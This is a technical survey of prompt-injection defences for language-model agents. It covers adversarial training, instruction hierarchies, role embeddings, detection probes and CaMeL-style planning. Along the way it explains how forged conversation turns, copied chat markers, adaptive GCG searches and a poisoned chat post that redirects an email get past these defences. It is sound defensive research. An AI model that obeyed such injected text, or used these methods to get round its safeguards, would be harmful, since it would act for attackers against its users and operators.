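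Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The remaining 10% are forged turns, which still come at the end. This change alone raised AgentDojo task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%.

SecAlign took its training responses from an existing dataset written by an older model. Meta-SecAlign instead uses responses the model itself wrote before training, one to the clean task and one to the injected instruction alone. When GPT-5 wrote the responses, 28.5% of InjecAgent attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5% when the model wrote its own. Chen and colleagues think that responses in an unfamiliar style train the model mainly to imitate that style rather than to resist attacks.

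The figures below are percentages for Llama-3.3-70B. SEP is a benchmark of 9,160 examples, each with a different injected request, and WASP tests agents that browse the web.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP, tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 50.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
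| SEP, attack success | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| GCG search, attack success | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

The fall on WASP is one task out of 37. The rise on AgentDojo is specific to this model, and Chen and colleagues don't know why its original version did so badly. On Qwen3.6-27B, task completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request after the tool output, which helps any model. Without this reminder, 2.3% of attacks succeeded against the trained Llama model, compared with 23.0% against the original.

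Two further tests suggest that the model had learned to do more than recognise the attacks used in training. Chen and colleagues hid between two and ten versions of the same injected instruction in the middle of news articles, a position never used in training. The attack succeeded 52.9% of the time on the original model and never on the trained one. They also asked the models to rewrite sentences that were commands, a test that a model would fail if it simply ignored commands in its data. The original model correctly rewrote 19.8% of the sentences instead of obeying them, and the trained model rewrote 78.9%.

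Both results are good evidence that the model treats text in the data role as data when nothing in it imitates another role. There is less evidence about forged roles. Meta-SecAlign assumes the encoding guarantee, that the library keeps untrusted text inside its message. Chen and colleagues tested forged turns with unfamiliar fake delimiters on SEP and on a set of general instructions, but the injections in AgentDojo and InjecAgent did not copy the model's chat template. These tests did not include the attack that worked so well for Edelman and colleagues, a complete forged exchange in an agent's tool output.

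### Training on the instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, including those written by strangers. Real operating systems give programs different levels of access, and they meant the hierarchy to do the same for messages.

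The original instruction hierarchy had three levels: system messages, user messages and tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how GPT-3.5 was trained on synthetic conflicts between these levels, using both example responses and human feedback. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. In the SecAlign tests, GPT-4o mini followed an injection telling it to ignore its instructions only 1% of the time, but it could not be tested with attacks that need its weights because it is a closed model.

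OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo and colleagues give the resulting policy an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. For each role in turn, from system down to tool, let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets have a response in common, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a one-sentence reply. The model can follow both instructions, so it should reply in one sentence without the PIN. If a tool result then contains a demand for the PIN, the model cannot follow all three instructions and should ignore the demand.

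Under a literal reading of the hierarchy, the model follows a tool's instruction if it conflicts with nothing above it, whereas StruQ's model must ignore every instruction in the data. A request in an email to forward a file might not contradict anything the user or the system has said. For the model to ignore that request, someone has to state that tool output carries no authority, or the model has to infer that the user wouldn't want the file sent.

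This difference could help explain why two commercial models followed far more injected instructions on one benchmark than on another. When Chen and colleagues put injections into tool output, GPT-5 followed 0.2% of those in AgentDojo but 52.6% of those in SEP, where many of the extra requests are harmless and can be answered alongside the real task. Gemini 3 Pro followed 2.3% and 74.6%. The models may recognise harmful requests without separating data from instructions, or they may obey a tool when they detect no conflict. SEP also counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works, which raises the rate. The services may have other defences, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of hierarchy training.

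In IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions, using cases where a short program could grade the reply. A system message might require valid JSON or forbid revealing a PIN, and another model would write a lower-ranking message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break that rule. The attacking model could test its drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them, so the attacks adapted as GPT-5-Mini improved. Reinforcement learning rewarded replies that followed the rule.

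A model could get a high score on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. The training set therefore includes harmless requests written to look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. The table shows results before and after training, in per cent.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Robustness against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8 | 88.2 |
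| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

Scores on science and mathematics hardly changed, so the main decline was in how much people would like the replies. The lack of progress between system and developer messages suggests that the model learned some levels of the ranking better than others.

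The trained model also resisted a fake system message better, but perhaps only because it recognised suspicious text. The message's encoding is unknown. The "Who Said What" test would be a better check of role attribution because its random filler text contains no such hints.

**Other recent training methods.** The paper on gravity-weighted optimisation extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises severe violations more heavily. *HIPO* (2026) scores system compliance and usefulness to the user separately, then maximises usefulness while keeping average compliance above a threshold. This guarantee is limited because an average can hide rare but serious violations. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends hierarchy training to instructions in images.

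All of these methods still depend on identifying the roles correctly. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training gives privileged labels more influence, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement.

### Attacks adapted to a trained defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks does not measure how well it resists an attacker who has studied it. Nasr and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *May I have your Attention?* makes a similar case against fine-tuned defences, using attacks designed around the target model's architecture.

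The developers of these defences had already found themselves that GCG still worked about half the time on StruQ's models and on the 70B versions of SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues accept that strong adaptive attacks, including those of Nasr and colleagues, still work against Meta-SecAlign, and write that prompt injection "is not solved".

They have two replies. One is that such searches take a lot of computation and often need access that real attackers lack. GCG may score up to 256,000 candidates for a single example and requires the model's weights. This is a fair point about closed models, but Meta released the weights of its two trained Llama models, so anyone can run the search on them. Attackers also don't always need the weights. The attack in which another language model revises its own injections needed only about 100 queries per example, and it worked 36% of the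 time on StruQ's Mistral model.

The other reply is that trained defences are only one layer of protection. The SecAlign paper recommends combining them with detection and with limits outside the model. These other layers may stop an attack that gets past the training, although attackers can adapt to them too.

Training against stronger attackers is a more direct response. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attackers and defenders improve against each other. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the model became highly robust to prompt injection. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn and image-based attacks. Edelman and colleagues ran their attack tests on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, so their results cannot show whether this training also protects against forged user messages.

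## Marking the source of every token

A reserved marker gives the role only once, at the start of a message. When the model reaches the last line of a long email, the marker may be thousands of tokens back. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that only a few tokens in such a prompt carry information about priority, and that this signal is likely to fade in long inputs. StruQ and SecAlign train the model to respect the boundary, but they still mark the role only at the start of each message.

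The server could instead attach a role to every token. It has the list of messages, so it can pass the model two lists of equal length, one of token ids and one of role numbers. If 0 stands for the system, 1 for the user and 2 for tool output, a ten-token email returned by a tool gets ten 2s, whatever an attacker wrote in it.

The role numbers distinguish a forged user message from a genuine one even when a server has turned copied markers into reserved ids, because every token of the forgery has the number for tool output.

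### Two ids for every word

In October 2024, the security company Preamble received US patent 12,118,471 for a design in which trusted and untrusted text use separate sets of tokens. The word "delete" would have one id in a user's request and another in an email, and the encoder for emails could produce only ids from the untrusted set. This extends the encoding guarantee from a few markers to the whole vocabulary.

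Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that learning separate vectors for instructions and data would double the model's embedding table, which holds one vector per id. With 150,000 ids and 4,096 numbers per vector, the second copy would add about 614 million parameters. The model would also need a lot of training text in which every token is labelled with a role, which ordinary web text lacks.

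Cheaper designs keep one table and calculate the second vector from the first.

### Adding a role vector or rotating the embedding

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a learned role vector to the embedding of each token:

x = E[token id] + S[role]

Wu and colleagues used four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, S has only 16,384 parameters, which the model learns during fine-tuning. Panickssery and Ackerman proposed the same operation in January 2025 and called it role embeddings. They also proposed a variant that adds the vector at several layers.

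ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters.

Suppose the embedding of "delete" is (3, 1, 2, −1), and ISE has learned the role vectors (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) for instructions and (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) for data.

| Method | "delete" as an instruction | "delete" as data |
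|---|---|---|
| No role label | (3, 1, 2, −1) | (3, 1, 2, −1) |
| ISE | (3.5, 1, 2, −0.5) | (3, 1.5, 1.5, −1) |
| ASIDE | (3, 1, 2, −1) | (−1, 3, 1, 2) |

With ISE, the two versions of a word always differ by the same vector, here (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), while with ASIDE the difference depends on the word. ASIDE's rotated vector has the same length as the original and is always at right angles to it.

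Wu and colleagues tested ISE with Llama-2-13B on StruQ's 208 examples. One of their four attacks forges a turn with a fake response followed by a fake user message. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training examples | Position of the injection | Attack | Text headings | Reserved delimiters | ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | End of the data | Average of four | 49.2 | 49.4 | 33.7 |
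| No attacks | End of the data | Forged turn | 95.2 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| Some attacks | End of the data | Average of four | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Some attacks | End of the data | Forged turn | 29.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some attacks | Start and end | Average of four | 19.5 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Some attacks | Start and end | Forged turn | 14.4 | 8.7 | 0.5 |

Without attacks in the training data, role vectors weakened the forged turn considerably, but it still worked more than half the time. With such attacks in the training data, reserved delimiters alone stopped almost all injections at the end, so ISE had little left to improve. ISE did help when injections appeared in places that training had not covered. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

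Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, whose standard template already has reserved markers. ISE raised the model's resistance to prompt injection by 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the attack and the training data. One of the three trained models refused harmless requests less often with ISE, while the other two refused them slightly more often.

**Results for ASIDE.** Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no attacks. Their fairly strong baseline used reserved tokens around the instructions and the data, and a written explanation of which was which. A model scores well on SEP, the benchmark of extra requests, if it follows a request in its instructions but ignores the same request in its data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than the baseline.

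The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the six models. BIPIA is another benchmark of indirect injections.

| Attacks | Reserved delimiters | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, standard | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, altered | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

The averages make ASIDE look more dependable than it was. In the last row, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3-8B, where success fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, and Mistral-7B, where it fell from 24.3% to 10.8%. On the other four models it changed by no more than 5 points, and it rose on one of them. The Qwen3-8B baseline also varied a lot between training runs.

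ISE did no better than reserved delimiters on the StruQ attacks here. In Wu and colleagues' own test, it had cut the average attack success rate by about 16 points when the training data contained no attacks. Both groups tested Llama-2-13B and trained it on versions of the same dataset. The training responses and baseline prompts may have differed enough to matter, but nothing clearly explains the gap. The benefit of a learned role vector seems to depend on the details of training.

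Zverev and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. With both ISE and ASIDE, the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the input. In later layers, their accuracy with ISE fell to roughly the level of the baseline, while their accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher than with the other methods.

### Repeating the label at every layer

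If the label fades on its way through the network, the model can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer its own table of role vectors. Before layer j processes a token with role k, it changes the token's vector x to

x′ = x + S_j[k]

The method, usually called AIR, also adds a role vector after the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so three roles need 33 × 3 × 4,096, or about 0.4 million, new parameters, roughly 0.005% of the model.

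The researchers trained three models with each kind of label. Training included attacks and used either correct responses alone, as in StruQ, or pairs of better and worse responses, as in SecAlign. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with any of the labels. The labels differed much more under GCG, the automated search that uses the model's weights. The figures are GCG's success rates in per cent.

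| Model | Training | Reserved delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct responses | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Response pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct responses | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Response pairs | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct responses | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Response pairs | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

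AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Its advantage over ISE was large on the smallest model but only 1.2 points in the last row, where ISE's rate was already low. The search ran for 200 steps against models trained on response pairs and 50 against the others, so the difference between the two training methods is probably larger than it appears in the table.

AIR generally had little effect on answer quality. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained on correct responses alone, whose win rate fell by 4.2%. Kariyappa and Suh tested only single-turn tasks and caution that good average results do not guarantee protection against stronger attacks.

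### Gaps in position numbers

A transformer also receives a position number for each token, normally counting up from zero. Wang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models had treated tokens nearer the start as more authoritative, used these numbers to separate roles. If the system message ends at position k, the user's message begins at k + 1 + d, where d is the size of the gap. With d = 512 and a system message at positions 0 to 8, the user's message begins at 521 instead of 9. The numbers still rise by one within each message, so the model can follow the order of the words.

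The table shows the percentage of attacks in each set that models resisted after training on the researchers' original dataset of harmless examples. The gap was 512 for Llama-3-8B and 256 for Gemma-2-9B.

| Model | Attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Marker vectors also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gandalf, summarisation | 90 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama | Gandalf, "ignore" | 86 | 89 | 94 |
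| Llama | TensorTrust, extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama | TensorTrust, hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma | Gandalf, summarisation | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma | Gandalf, "ignore" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma | TensorTrust, extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma | TensorTrust, hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped most against attempts to extract the system message. However, Llama improved more when Wang and colleagues added training examples with the system and user contents swapped. Combining these examples with a gap improved the models further, particularly when general advice came before the main task.

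The method adds no parameters and had little effect on ordinary use. Llama with a gap of 512 correctly checked 96% of genuine password attempts, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A gap is a weaker label than a role vector because the model has to infer the role from distances, which can be ambiguous. In a 1,000-token system message, the last token is further from the first token than from the start of the user's message. Wang and colleagues tested only two roles, but an agent's conversation may have dozens of messages from four or five roles.

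### A separate stream for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replaced the single sequence with a table that has one column per role. The model processes one row at a time. In each row, it reads the next token from every input column, and in each output column it either writes a token or leaves the cell empty.

A token in row t attends to the earlier rows of every column. Each column has its own position numbers. The model also adds a learned vector for the column to each token, as ISE does.

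The format doesn't need role markers, because the column identifies the role. If a user copies a marker into their column, its tokens still belong to that column, and the format has no real boundary marker for them to imitate. An attacker can still write text that sounds like someone else, and the model will read it.

To test security, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B twice each on the same ordinary instructions, once in the column format and once in a single stream. The training data contained no attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

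| Attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, single stream | Qwen2.5-7B, columns | Qwen3-4B, single stream | Qwen3-4B, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, standard | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| TensorTrust | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
| Gandalf | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |

Separate columns prevented many of the StruQ attacks but hardly any of the Gandalf attacks, in which the attacker tries to get the model to reveal a secret. The models had columns only for the system, the user and the assistant, and every attack arrived in the user's column, so the test measured whether the model could keep the user from overriding the system. An agent would also need a separate column for tool output to distinguish its user's requests from the text of an email.

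Columns also let the model start working before the user has finished typing. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced Qwen3-4B's total response time by 28% compared with a single-stream version, while accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.9%.

The main difficulty is getting training data. Text in which several parties write at the same time is rare, so Su and colleagues had other language models convert existing conversations or write new ones. They acknowledge that their models are small and had far less training than current chat models. In their tests every column could read all the others, so an injection could still influence the reply directly. They suggest limiting which columns can read which.

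### What the label can and cannot guarantee

In all these designs, the label depends on which message a token came from, not on its characters. Even if an attacker copied a role marker exactly and a faulty server turned it into a reserved id, the token would keep its tool label, rotated vector or place in the tool column. A forged boundary would also not create a gap in the position numbers.

Like safe encoding, this protection depends on the application tracking where each passage came from. Copying is also a problem, because tokens are labeled by who wrote them, not by where the wording came from. If a model repeats an email's instruction in its reply, the copy is labeled as model output.

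Adding these labels to a finished model is also harder for operators than changing its encoder. The model needs new code to receive the labels and further training to use them, so in practice the model's developer decides whether to use them.

A token's label is only one of the model's inputs, so a correct label doesn't always stop an attack. In Kariyappa and Suh's GCG tests, attacks on AIR succeeded up to 22.6% of the time even though every injected token had the right label.

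Zverev and colleagues showed that a label can affect a model's behaviour without fully controlling it. They took 1,000 SEP examples with an extra request in the data and gave only that request the embeddings used for instructions. Their ASIDE model followed the request almost twice as often as when the request had data embeddings. The data embeddings therefore reduced how often the model followed such requests, but did not prevent it entirely.

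A label can be too weak to make much difference. Kariyappa and Suh at first gave their role vectors small random starting values, which worked for the Llama models but not for Qwen. They think these were too small compared with Qwen's much larger internal vectors. Starting values five times as large made the defence more effective.

A model trained on clean conversations may also learn to rely little on the label, because the style of the text usually indicates the same role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, style often outweighed genuine markers, and the same could happen with labels. The gains from ASIDE and separate columns show that models do learn from clean examples to use labels, but the attacks that still succeed suggest that they learn this only in part.

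### Tests on spoofed markers

Edelman and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams all reported better resistance to prompt injection, but that none had tested forged special tokens.

The observation needs a small qualification for ISE. Wu and colleagues tested a forged turn that imitates a reply and a new user message, using plain role names instead of chat-template markers. With no attacks in the training data, ISE reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 59.6%, which is encouraging but far from a solution. Kariyappa and Suh also tried a made-up reply, but it worked only 3.8% of the time on their undefended models, so the test could not show much improvement.

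A harder test would put a complete forged conversation, with copied markers, into the tool output of an agent whose model has role labels. The test should be run with the markers split into ordinary tokens and again with them encoded as reserved tokens, to cover servers that break the encoding guarantee. In the second case, the token ids would mark the text as a new user message while the labels marked it as tool output, a conflict that never occurs in clean training data.

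## Checks outside the model's own judgement

A language model has to infer who wrote each passage, but the server builds the prompt from a list of messages and can record the true role of every token. Role vectors and separate streams pass this record to the model as an extra input, which the model may underuse. The server can also keep the record and compare it with the role that the model seems to have assigned. If a passage came from a tool and the model treats it as the user's words, the server can stop the agent before it acts.

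For this, the server needs to find out what the model has inferred. Edelman and colleagues tried two ways.

### Probes trained on random tokens

The researchers first asked the model who had sent a passage, but an injected line could make the model answer wrongly while the attack still worked. Asking about every part of every tool result would also take a lot of computation.

They then turned to role probes, the linear classifiers that read a role from the model's activations. Their probe has only two classes, tool output and everything else. For each token i in a tool result, it estimates q_i, the probability that the model takes the token for something other than tool output. The server flags the tool result if

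max q_i > τ

where the maximum is over all its tokens and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. With an average instead of a maximum, an attacker could hide a short forgery in a long page of harmless text.

Each probe was trained on 86,650 conversations made of random text. The conversations follow the model's own chat template and have a plausible order of turns, such as a tool call followed by a tool result, but every message is filled with random ordinary tokens, and the tool names are random too. The median turn is 40 tokens long. Training used eight tokens of tool output and eight tokens from user or assistant messages in each conversation.

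The probe cannot learn what tool output usually looks like, because it is trained on random text that gives no hint of who wrote it. It responded to forged messages as well as genuine markers, so its output can disagree with the server's record of the true role, which is necessary for detecting forgeries. The model apparently represents a role in a similar way whether a genuine marker or a forgery suggested it.

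### Detection with few false alarms

An agent reads many harmless tool results for each malicious one, so a detector that often raises false alarms is impractical. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how many attacks the probes caught while flagging at most 1% of clean samples.

The clean samples were 128 AgentDojo runs, 1,516 runs from the researchers' own tests with harmless-looking requests, and 512 agent conversations from a public dataset. The attacks ranged from text that only sounded like a user to complete forgeries with copied markers. The researchers kept only attacks that had hijacked the model at least once in eight runs. On both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes could catch more than 99% of these attacks without flagging any clean sample.

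The researchers' own probes were trained without any injections or even coherent sentences, yet they did better than probes trained on single messages, as in the tomato experiment. The researchers had tried more than a hundred versions of the single-message probes for each model and compared their own probes with the best one. Their probes also did better than classifiers trained on actual injections. Classifiers trained only on injections without fake markers did worst.

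There were no false alarms in 2,156 clean samples, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent service that processes 10,000 tool results a day could raise 14 false alarms daily. Some harmless material may be especially difficult. For example, a support agent might read saved chat logs, and the model could misattribute the real user messages inside that tool result.

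The researchers did not report a test against an attacker who adapts to the probe. Someone with the model's weights could search for text that the model obeys even though every token scores below the probe's threshold. The search will be hard if the probe measures the same signal that makes the model obey, but it may succeed if the probe measures something that merely accompanies that signal.

The method also detects only role spoofing, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone sends an email saying that company policy requires all assistants to forward invoices to a certain address. The email isn't disguised as a user message, so a model can attribute it correctly and still follow the instruction. The probe's output then matches the server's record, so the server has no mismatch to act on.

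### Role probes in another setting

Role probes did much worse in a comparison published the same month. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five detectors that read a model's internal state and tested them on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. The role probes had an AUC of 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

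The difference in setting explains much of the gap. Gupta and Tembey put the trusted task and the untrusted text in one user message, under the headings "Task" and "External content". The server would record both as user text, so comparing its record with the model's attribution could not expose an attack. Their probes instead measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message, averaged over up to 16 tokens. The probes were also trained on single documents, and many of the attacks were not written to imitate another role. Gupta and Tembey call this an exploratory adaptation. The results are therefore weak evidence about the detector of Edelman and colleagues, but they do show that an application that pastes external text into a user message can no longer detect attacks by comparing recorded roles with the model's attribution.

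The comparison also separates successful attacks from failed ones, and the table gives the AUC for each group against the same harmless prompts. PIShield is a classifier trained to detect whether a prompt contains an injection, and Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the trusted task to the untrusted text.

| Detector | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
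|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at finding attacks that failed. A blatant demand to ignore all instructions is easy for a classifier to recognise and probably easy for the model to refuse, so a detector can get a good overall score by catching attacks that would have done no harm. Role probes and Attention Tracker were better at finding attacks that succeeded, but their scores here are too low for a server to use them to block tool results without many false alarms.

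### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already runs probes in many of its products. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, the probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. As described, their task is closer to PIShield's than to a comparison of roles.

Anthropic tested the probes with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each scenario. It had practised on earlier models for the coding scenarios, and on the test cases themselves for the computer-use scenarios, where the model operates a graphical interface. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it acts.

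| Setting and model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 0.18% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
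| Computer use, Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5, no thinking | 0.39% | 0.43% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding, the probes removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 5 with thinking, leaving roughly 14 in 8,000 attempts. They made almost no difference to attacks on Mythos 5. The small rise in the last row is one more success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic attributes to noise. The tables do not show how often the probes flagged harmless tool results.

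The system card compares Opus 5 browser agents without safeguards to the same agents in auto mode. With thinking enabled, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none in auto mode. Auto mode uses both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the contribution of the probes is unknown. Because the classifier judges what the agent is about to do, it can stop a harmful action even when the probes have missed its cause.

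The Decoder's headline for this result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is optimistic. Anthropic was more cautious in November 2025. Its best browser configuration still let 1.4% of attacks through, and the company wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. The Opus 5 tests also do not show whether the probes would catch complete forged conversations. Opus 5 accepted these every time in the short, harmless-looking tasks that Edelman and colleagues wrote, though much less often in AgentDojo.

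### A truthful label with a harmful influence

Suppose that attribution were perfect, so the model always identified the role of every token correctly. An attacker could still do harm.

A user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and send him a contract. An attacker who can post in the channel writes that Bob's address has changed and gives their own as the new one. The post contains no role marker, does not imitate the user and does not tell the agent to do anything. The server labels the post as tool output, the model attributes it to a tool, and a role probe correctly finds nothing wrong, but the agent still sends the contract to the attacker.

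The agent took the address from the channel, as its user had asked. The model made no mistake about roles, so better role training would not help.

A much stricter rule would prevent this. Let g(s, d) be the model's response to the instructions s and the data d. The rule would require

g(s, d) = g(s, d′) for all data d and d′

so that nothing in the data could affect the response. But a model that followed this rule would write the same summary of every email. Tool results have to influence an agent's answer, or there would be no reason to fetch them. A role label identifies the source of that influence without showing whether it is harmful.

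### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

A workable definition has to let data influence the answer while denying it the power to give orders. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, the paper that introduced the SEP benchmark, proposed one. They treat a model as a function g that takes instructions and data as separate arguments and returns a probability distribution over responses. Its separation score is

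sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

In this formula, s is a task, d is its data, and x is a short extra request called the probe (unrelated to a role probe). D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and E is the average over many examples. The formula compares the response when the probe is in the data with the response when it is in the instructions.

If a model joins its two arguments into one text, and that text is the same whether the request is in the instructions or the data, the score is zero. A model that carries out the request only when it is in the instructions should have a high score. So should a model that carries it out only when it is in the data, because the formula measures the size of the difference and ignores its direction.

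The practical version of the score removes this loophole. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the extra request is to say what a group of crows is called. A model that carries out the request will write "murder", a word unlikely to appear in a judgement of sentiment. The score is based only on examples in which the telltale word appears when the request is in the instructions. It is the share of these in which the word does not appear when the request is in the data. If the word appears in 80 of 100 examples in the first case, and is absent from 60 of these 80 in the second, the score is 75%.

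Zverev and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, which scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special prompts. More capable models often did worse, perhaps because they can do the task and answer the extra question too. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, for example, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to write the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of requests in the instructions that they carried out, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

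The problem can occur without an attacker. In another example, a model had instructions to summarise emails and never act on requests inside them. One email was a friendly invitation whose sender asked for a confirmation, and the model sent it.

Even a perfect score would not protect the contract, because the score measures whether a model carries out requests in its data. The attacker's post contained no request, only a false statement about Bob's address, which a model could still treat as true.

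In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection cannot be fixed the way SQL injection can, by strictly separating commands from data. OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The remedy for SQL injection was also limited, because a database that keeps commands and data apart will still store a false address.

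### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

If the model cannot provide the separation, ordinary software around it can provide part of it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, decides which tools to call before any model reads untrusted text. It builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while another reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

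1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
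4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and these records, and either allows or denies the call.

For the contract, the plan might be:

```
posts = read_channel("team")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", posts)
send_message(address, contract)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before anyone opens the channel. Its only input is the request, so nothing an attacker posts can change the plan. CaMeL thus applies the strict no-influence rule to the part of the system that chooses actions. This does much less damage than applying the rule to the whole agent.

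This guarantee doesn't depend on role attribution. The quarantined model may treat every spoofed role marker in the channel as real, including one that a faulty server has converted to a reserved id. The attacker then controls the value of `address`, but cannot add a fourth line that deletes files.

The attacker can still replace Bob's address, so the policy has to guard against that. In the version by Nikolaou and colleagues, a policy for direct messages can require that the recipient come from a trusted source. This would deny the last line and protect the contract, but it would also deny that line if the channel contained Bob's real address. The policy checks where a value came from and cannot verify that the value is correct.

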